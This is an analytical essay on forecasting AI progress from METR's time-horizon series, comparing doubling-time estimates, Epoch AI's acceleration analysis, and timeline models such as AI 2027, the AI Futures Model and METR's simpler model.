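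These results show a gap in level at one date. Technology writer Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is also growing. Naam compares time horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the index estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model of September 1, 2026, the index implies a horizon of almost 27 hours, while OpenAI's data imply about 12 minutes.

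If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would trail the benchmarks by five doublings, or about a year and a half at recent rates, and the slope would be the same. Naam reports that the ratio did not stay constant, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. Slower growth is a more serious problem for the trend than a constant gap, but the comparison covers only four months. It also relies on 80% horizons, which depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, and on a conversion from an index instead of direct measurements. Employees may give AI harder or vaguer tasks as they come to trust it, which would hold down the success rate while the models improve. Testing several generations of models on the same company tasks would separate these explanations.

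### Forecasting models that came later

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of about one hour. METR's paper gave a long-run doubling time of about seven months (207 days in the fit that includes o3) and noted that horizons since 2024 might be doubling every four months. The table shows what each rate predicts, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for three later models that set records on METR's chart.

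| Model | Released | Forecast at 207 days | Forecast at 4 months | METR's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 4.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 7.1 hours | about 12 hours |

Claude Opus 4.5 provides the cleanest comparison. METR first scored it on the original 170 tasks, all chosen before the model existed, and the model was not close to completing all of them. Extrapolating at the four-month rate gives almost exactly its measured horizon, while the long-run rate gives about half.

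The long-run forecast for Opus 4.6 is 3.2 hours, which is below METR's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from the trend line instead of from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already a little above it, would have lowered the forecast to about 2.5 hours. The four-month forecast is inside the interval and matches the 7 hours that METR got for Opus 4.6 after removing the public tasks.

Growth rates from later data give forecasts closer to 12 hours. In January 2026, METR published doubling times since 2024 of 109 days on the original suite and 89 days on the revised one, which would put Opus 4.6 at about 9 and 15 hours, respectively. But METR needed 2025 models to calculate those rates, so nobody could have made these forecasts in February 2025.

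The three oldest models explain only part of why the forecast was too slow. Leaving them out and using the doubling time since 2023, 172 days, gives about 4 hours for Opus 4.6, which is still too low. Most of the error comes from averaging the slow growth of 2023 with the faster growth that followed. Horizons kept growing exponentially, as METR's chart implied, but at the recent rate rather than the long-run one.

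Forecasters who adjusted for this still overestimated progress in some cases and underestimated it in others. Greenblatt had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which could have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached about a quarter of that. On January 14, 2026, when the record was about five hours, Cotra forecast a record of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of it being below about 15 hours and the same chance of it being above about 40. Within a month, Opus 4.6 had covered more than half the doublings expected for the year.

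The comparison is itself incomplete because METR doesn't test every strong model. The page for its live chart lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a horizon, and METR warns there against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable systems. An untested model could have been ahead of the ones in the table, which would make the long-run forecast look even slower.

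### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures: its capability index, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each, ranging from a straight line to a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date. To compare them, it fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date and measured how far the curve's predictions were from the next six months of results. It then added another result and repeated the test.

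For three of the four measures, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. For the fourth measure, the WeirdML index, a single straight line fit best.

Epoch AI reached the same conclusion when it prepared the data in other ways, including one that filled in values between releases so that more frequent releases alone would not look like faster progress. The exact shape of the speed-up is less certain, because several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted some measures almost as well as the two lines. Epoch AI also chose to test a split between reasoning and other models after people had seen reasoning models do well. Scoring the curves on later results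 reduces the effect of this hindsight but doesn't remove it.

Hardly any of this analysis depends on retrospective scores for very old models. The data begin in 2023, apart from a GPT-3.5 score from March 2022 that Epoch AI added to its index. The analysis can therefore show that progress sped up after 2023, but not whether progress was faster in 2023 than in 2019.

Companies sped up at different times. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes, observed in November 2026 that the 2024 break in Epoch AI's index came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's models kept to their earlier pace until late 2025, then sped up by a similar factor of about two. Anthropic took the lead because it had been improving slightly faster before its break. On this account, each company sped up once, and the record appeared to speed up twice because a different company held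 it each time.

This matters for extrapolation, because two accelerations at the frontier would suggest that a third may follow. One acceleration per company instead suggests that both adopted the same kind of training at different times, and that the next increase would need a different cause. The data for each company are sparse, so this reading of the index is plausible but far from demonstrated.

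### Explaining the faster pace

A change in the measurements could make steady progress look faster. The switch from short questions to agent work happened too early to explain the speed-up. METR's January 2026 revision of its suite doesn't explain it either, because GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 had already exceeded the long-run forecast on the original tasks.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is a better candidate, because some growth in 2024 could have come easily there. But the horizon grew from one hour to nearly five between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, well above that stretch, and doubled about every four months. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were both inside the stretch, where growth should have been easiest, yet the horizon hardly grew between them. Correcting for the flat stretch would therefore increase the contrast between 2023 and 2025.

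Training aimed at tasks of this kind explains more. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in those two fields. WeirdML also involves programming, but it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on. Its pace stayed steady, as one would expect if the speed-up depends on training for a particular way of working. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in pace.

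Measurements taken before reinforcement learning also support the trend. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI has published this figure for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed sample of its own code. If OpenAI's staff wrote that code recently, GPT-3.5's figure is a retrospective score too. But every model predicts the same text, so nobody has to write questions, choose a scaffold or time people doing tasks.

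Loss and the capability indices show the acceleration in different years. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, reports METR's calculation that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a break then. The article also reports Kaplan's view that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on Epoch AI's index while barely changing loss.

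To explain this mismatch, METR researchers hypothesize in a research note that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, a skill that loss doesn't measure. Both indexes let models write long answers, so progress in that skill can raise their scores even when loss barely changes. The researchers think the balance between loss and this skill has varied over time among OpenAI's models, which could be why the indexes don't show the break seen in loss. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

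The evidence suggests that progress really has accelerated, but mostly on work a program can check. Models trained with reinforcement learning can do longer software tasks than their predecessors, and the results on METR's original suite are hard to explain otherwise. It is much less certain whether they have improved as quickly at other work, because most of the series that could show this also come from automatically scored benchmarks.

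### Tasks of up to 200 hours

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues extended METR's suite to tasks rated at up to 200 hours of human work. They found that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months (range 2.1 to 4.9), or growing about tenfold a year (range roughly fivefold to fiftyfold). The doubling-time range includes the four-month rate that METR noted in early 2025 but not the long-run rate of nearly seven months.

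Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a horizon that doubles every 207 days would reach about 8 hours by November 2026, the date of this update, and one that doubles every four months would reach about 37 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or some 40 hours. The faster rate has therefore held up over 21 months, or about five doublings.

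That agreement is less solid than the earlier match for Opus 4.5, because few of the new tasks have formal human baselines and most of their lengths are estimates. Baselines are slow to collect, since two attempts at a single 200-hour task would take ten working weeks and METR discards attempts that fail. In METR's earlier suite, a researcher's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and the error may be larger for a month of work than for an afternoon's.

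Random errors of this kind partly cancel out, but an error shared by the longest tasks would change the slope. Between Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and a model at 40 hours there are three doublings. If the longest tasks really take half as long as their ratings, the newer model's horizon is 20 hours, which is only two doublings. A doubling time of 3.6 months would then become 5.4 months, above the top of the published range. If the ratings were too low by the same factor, the doubling time would fall to 2.7 months.

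The reliability of the link between the old and new trends depends on which earlier models also attempted the new tasks. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would add nothing, since GPT-3 already fails tasks that take a person a few minutes. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 would be far more useful. They complete many of the old tasks, but not nearly all, and would probably complete some of the shorter new ones, so a difference in difficulty between the two suites would show up in their scores. If only the newest models attempted the new tasks, and those tasks happened to suit AI, every horizon after the switch would be inflated and growth would appear faster.

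METR also chose these tasks knowing what the models of 2026 could do, and if it favored tasks that those models fail, the trend will exaggerate the progress of later models. Rerunning GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 can't reveal this bias, because weaker models usually fail the tasks that the best models fail. A better test would score the next models on two sets of long tasks, one that METR filtered by difficulty for current models and one that people drew from real projects before any model had tried them.

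## What timeline models take from the series

A timeline model estimates when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as doing all of a company's programming. To make such an estimate from METR's series, a forecaster needs the current time horizon h, the horizon H that the target requires, and the doubling time D. If the doubling time stays constant, the wait is

T = D · log₂(H / h)

An error in the starting horizon h shifts the forecast by the same number of months however distant the target is, while an error in the doubling time D changes the wait in proportion, so it matters more for distant targets. For o1, which was eight doublings short of a one-month horizon, Kwa and colleagues estimated that a starting horizon half as long would delay reaching that target by 0.6 years, and a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

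The same rule applies to smaller errors. A 10% error in the doubling time moves the date as much as a 1.7-fold error in the starting horizon over eight doublings, and as much as a threefold error over 16.

### METR's one-month extrapolation

METR's own forecast extends the straight line to a horizon of one working month (167 hours), which it reaches in about mid-2029, with an 80% interval roughly two years wide. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees begin to produce economic value after about that long, so a system with this horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as a new hire does.

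This forecast extends the trend across all 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025 without adjustment. It ignores any change in pace and the difference between METR's tasks and real work, which Kwa and colleagues consider the main sources of uncertainty. Refitting the line to the published horizons shows how much the forecast date depends on the oldest models.

| Change to the data | Doubling time | One-month horizon |
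| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 207 days | July 2029 |
| Halve GPT-2's horizon to remove lucky guesses | 196 days | April 2029 |
| Leave out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 185 days | December 2028 |
| Double the horizons of all three | 234 days | March 2030 |
| Count every longer task as five times shorter | 280 days | about the start of 2033 |

The last row is an extreme case, because the gap between contractors and maintainers is probably much smaller than fivefold on METR's tasks. Its change delays the date so much because it lowers the recent horizons, so more doublings are needed, and makes each doubling take longer. The other changes move the date by less than nine months.

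Removing the pre-2023 models would bring METR's date for the one-month horizon forward by about seven months and make it much less certain. The nine remaining models are compatible with doubling times from 130 to 255 days, which put the date anywhere between August 2027 and September 2030.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. For the timing, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would develop a "superhuman coder". This is a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and that needs little enough computing power for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its total.

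One of their two methods extends METR's trend. It uses these inputs, with lengths of tasks in working time (2,000 hours a year):

| Input | Median | 80% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current 80% horizon (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 15 minutes | fixed |
| Horizon needed, according to Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Horizon needed, according to Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
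| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to make the system fast and cheap | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

Lifland thought six months would be enough if the tasks were real work and the human times came from the best people. The ten-year figure allows for METR's tasks being easier than real work and its human times being longer than the best people's.

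Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes 16.3 doublings, or about six years at a constant rate. Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians for this method both came out in 2027, much sooner than a constant rate implies, for two reasons. First, Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth is superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In that case, the 16.3 doublings take about three years. Second, the simulation assumes that AI systems speed up AI research along the way.

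Lifland and Jurkovic's doubling time of 4.5 months is a compromise between three estimates: 7 months for METR's full record, 3.5 months for models since 2024, and 2.5 months for SWE-bench Verified. They considered the longer trends the most robust but noted that the latest ones were faster. They don't give the weights, so the effect of removing the pre-2023 models is uncertain. The geometric mean of the three estimates is 3.9 months. Removing the pre-2023 models lowers the full-record estimate from 7 months to 5.7 and the mean to 3.7. With that mean, a target 16 doublings away would arrive about four months sooner.

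The SWE-bench estimate has more influence. METR derived it from human times that were probably far too short for the easiest fixes. Using contractors' times instead would raise the estimate to about 5 months. The mean would then be 5.1 months, which would put the same target a year and a half later.

The old models also affect how likely superexponential growth seems. Lifland and Jurkovic's evidence for it includes the fall in doubling time from 7 months over the whole record to 3.5 months since 2024. Without the old models, the fall is only from 5.7 to 3.5 months, which is weaker evidence. Removing them would slightly shorten the estimated doubling time, which would make the forecast date earlier, but it would also weaken the case that the doubling time will keep shrinking, which would make the date later.

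Their other argument for superexponential growth doesn't depend on old models. For people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one day to two. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond the last horizon* points out that a good programmer can write both short and long programs, while a poor one can write neither. If AI systems become like people in this respect, their measured horizons should eventually rise very steeply.

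Even a large error in GPT-2's score would matter less than the choice of target horizon. Lifland's 80% range for the horizon needed spans nearly 14 doublings, or more than five years if each doubling takes 4.5 months.

### titotal's critique

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, June 2025) attacked the forecast's assumptions and its fit to past data. A response, *The practical value of flawed models*, explains that much of the critique concerns the superexponential curve. The responder had also distrusted the curve and set its probability to about zero when trying out the simulation.

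On this curve, METR's measurement of current models has almost no influence on the forecast date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in about December 2028, whatever its starting value. Starting at 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes would delay a ten-year horizon by only about four months, compared with more than two years if the doubling time were constant.

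Lifland responds in an appendix to the forecast that the starting horizon shouldn't be changed without adjusting other assumptions. The arguments for superexponential growth are stronger at long horizons, so someone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also give such growth a lower initial probability. An update in May 2025 built this into the simulation by making superexponential growth more likely as horizons lengthen.

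Running the curves backwards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute horizon shows how well they fit the past. METR's measurements appear here as approximate 80% horizons, which are a sixth to a quarter as long as the published 50% horizons.

| | At GPT-4's release | At GPT-2's release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant doubling time of 4.5 months | 22 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 54 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
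| METR's measurements | 54 to 81 seconds | 0.4 to 0.6 seconds |

The superexponential curve matches GPT-4 and is about three times too high for GPT-2, which an error in the short tasks could explain. A constant growth rate gives values that are too low for both models. So superexponential growth alone doesn't conflict with the results for these models, but the recent pace can't have held since 2019.

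These curves are simplified, however. The full simulation also included AI speeding up research, and a bug exaggerated this effect. In Lifland and Jurkovic's example, progress halfway to a superhuman coder should have been 1.87 times its normal pace, but the code made it 3.06 times. They estimate that the bug changed the model's median date by about nine months. The forecasters later found that fixing it made the simulated paths match past horizons much better, but GPT-5's slightly worse.

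GPT-5 was a weak test of the curve's shape because both simplified curves predict nearly the same 80% horizon for it, about 32 minutes. METR's estimate was 25 minutes. The curves differ far more in 2019, so the retrospective scores are more useful than a single new model for judging the bend.

The forecasters accepted that titotal had found several mistakes and places where they had explained themselves badly, and paid a $500 bounty. They didn't accept that the critique overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland had already moved the median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added 13 months, and the new treatment of superexponential growth added five. None of the changes he lists altered the 4.5-month doubling time or the years it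 was based on. titotal thought that the new version dealt with some of the objections but that most still stood.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely each calculation and graph should match past data, and concludes that titotal's standard was too strict in several places. A strict standard is fair when forecasters use past data as evidence for a curve. But Lifland and Jurkovic's case for the bend in their curve was largely conceptual, and a good fit to METR's data could not have confirmed it, because several differently shaped curves fit those data about equally well.

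### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the earlier forecast in December 2025. It predicts when an "Automated Coder", an AI that can take over all of an AI project's coding, will arrive. The model first extends METR's trend to a guess at the time horizon such an AI would need. It then adjusts for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for doublings that become easier as horizons lengthen.

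With median settings, the new model's forecast for a superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old model. Most of the difference came from modeling more cautiously how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and little came from new data on horizons.

The overview of the method doesn't specify which years of METR's data determine the slope, so it is unclear whether removing the pre-2023 models would have changed the December result. The next revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), switched to TH1.1 and cut the estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, citing the trend since 2024, so the oldest models should have little influence on its slope. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

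The model is far more sensitive to how much easier each doubling becomes. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this setting could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A long record might help estimate the setting, since a gradual bend is easier to detect over seven years than over two. But much of the apparent bend comes from slow growth between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, and the measure of that growth depends on GPT-2's uncertain horizon.

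By August 2026 the forecasters were relying on horizons much less. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes "huge weaknesses" in the method. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about the bend. The forecasters also began estimating how capable an Automated Coder must be from the leading AI company's revenue and from coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the company's programmers.

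The AI Futures Project gives most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and a simple version of that method uses the same arithmetic as a time-horizon forecast. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, and that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles every five months. Going from a gain of 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. An error in the doubling time affects this forecast less than the 2025 one because the target is much closer.

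Uplift is also hard to measure. The estimate of its growth comes partly from surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 1.25 times and, seven months later, 4 times. The first survey covered 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, so the two groups may not be comparable. But this method didn't require anyone to write tasks for retired models, and removing the pre-2023 horizons would not affect it.

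All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the methods share one model of how computing power, staff and automation drive progress, and mistakes in that model would affect all three.

The latest forecast moves further from the series. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029.

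The new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

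Their summary omits the years the historical rate covers, so readers can't tell whether removing the pre-2023 models would change it. Any effect would probably be small compared with the uncertainty in the speed-up. The top of METR's range for Anthropic's pace is 2.3 times the bottom, while doubling the three oldest models' horizons or excluding those models changes the long-run doubling time by less than 15%.

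### METR's model without time horizons

METR's simpler model of February 2026 makes no use of time horizons. Thomas Kwa, who had led the work on the original series, reduced the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to 8 and left horizons out because he thought they were too poorly defined to settle how growth bends. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, depends on effective compute, which is computing power C multiplied by the efficiency of the software S:

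f = σ(v(log(C·S) − log E))

Here E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v measures how quickly further gains turn into more automation. As f rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, and research speeds up. The median forecast is that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in 2032.

Removing the pre-2023 horizons would not change this result directly. It could affect it indirectly, because METR describes the parameter values as educated guesses drawn partly from other timeline models, and suggests horizons as one possible way to estimate v in the future.

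Dropping the series doesn't remove the problem of slope and level. In the model, f is between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. If that pace held, starting from 25% rather than 50% would delay 99% automation by a little over a year, with v in the middle of its range. With f at 37.5%, varying v across its full range would change the wait for 99% automation from 3 years to more than 8. METR also found in its own tests that v and the rate of diminishing returns to software research matter most.

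A long historical record can't help much with v. METR thinks a test on pre-2026 data is probably infeasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. The model therefore avoids the errors in GPT-2's score, but it also lacks the check against past data that titotal wanted from AI 2027.

### Which years to fit

Forecasters who fit trends only to recent models argue that AI development changed in 2024, probably because of reinforcement learning. In their view, the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 reflects how fast an older method improved and is little help in predicting the next two years.

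Later results favour the faster trend. Extrapolations at the long-run rate greatly underestimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, and METR's longer tasks gave a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026. A faster trend can also change forecasts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* cites doublings of about 3.5 months in 2025, and raises the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. It makes a much bolder forecast for easily checked software tasks, with time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026.

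A record that includes both slow and fast periods may be a better guide to the next decade than the recent fast period alone. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the 2024–2025 trend because it contained only seven frontier models. Data from later models has largely resolved that problem, but the fast period is still less than three years long, and a forecast of ten years of work requires extrapolating far beyond it. The speed-up may also be temporary, since the compute used for reinforcement learning can't grow faster than computing budgets for long.

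The two sides partly disagree about whether the speed-up is a change in slope or in level. If horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then return to doubling every 7 months, they end up about ten times as long as they would have been otherwise, and models reach every later target two years early. This temporary burst shifts the trend line upwards without changing its long-run slope. If the fast pace continues, the slope itself has changed and the time saved keeps growing.

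How much this matters now depends on the target. Suppose, for illustration, that the best models of November 2026 have a horizon of 40 hours. The waits are then:

| Assumption from November 2026 | One month of work | Ten years of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 7 months | 2.7 years |
| Doubling every 3.6 months for a year, then every 207 days | 7 months | 4.2 years |
| Doubling every 207 days | 14 months | 5.1 years |

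Even at the slow rate, the forecast date for a month of work would then be about a year and a half earlier than the mid-2029 estimate in METR's paper. A month of work is only two doublings away, so the recent rate is the natural choice and an error in GPT-2's horizon hardly matters. Ten years of work is nine doublings away, so that forecast depends heavily on how long the fast period lasts. Progress was slower among the models from 2019 to 2022, but their results can't be used to predict when it will slow down again.
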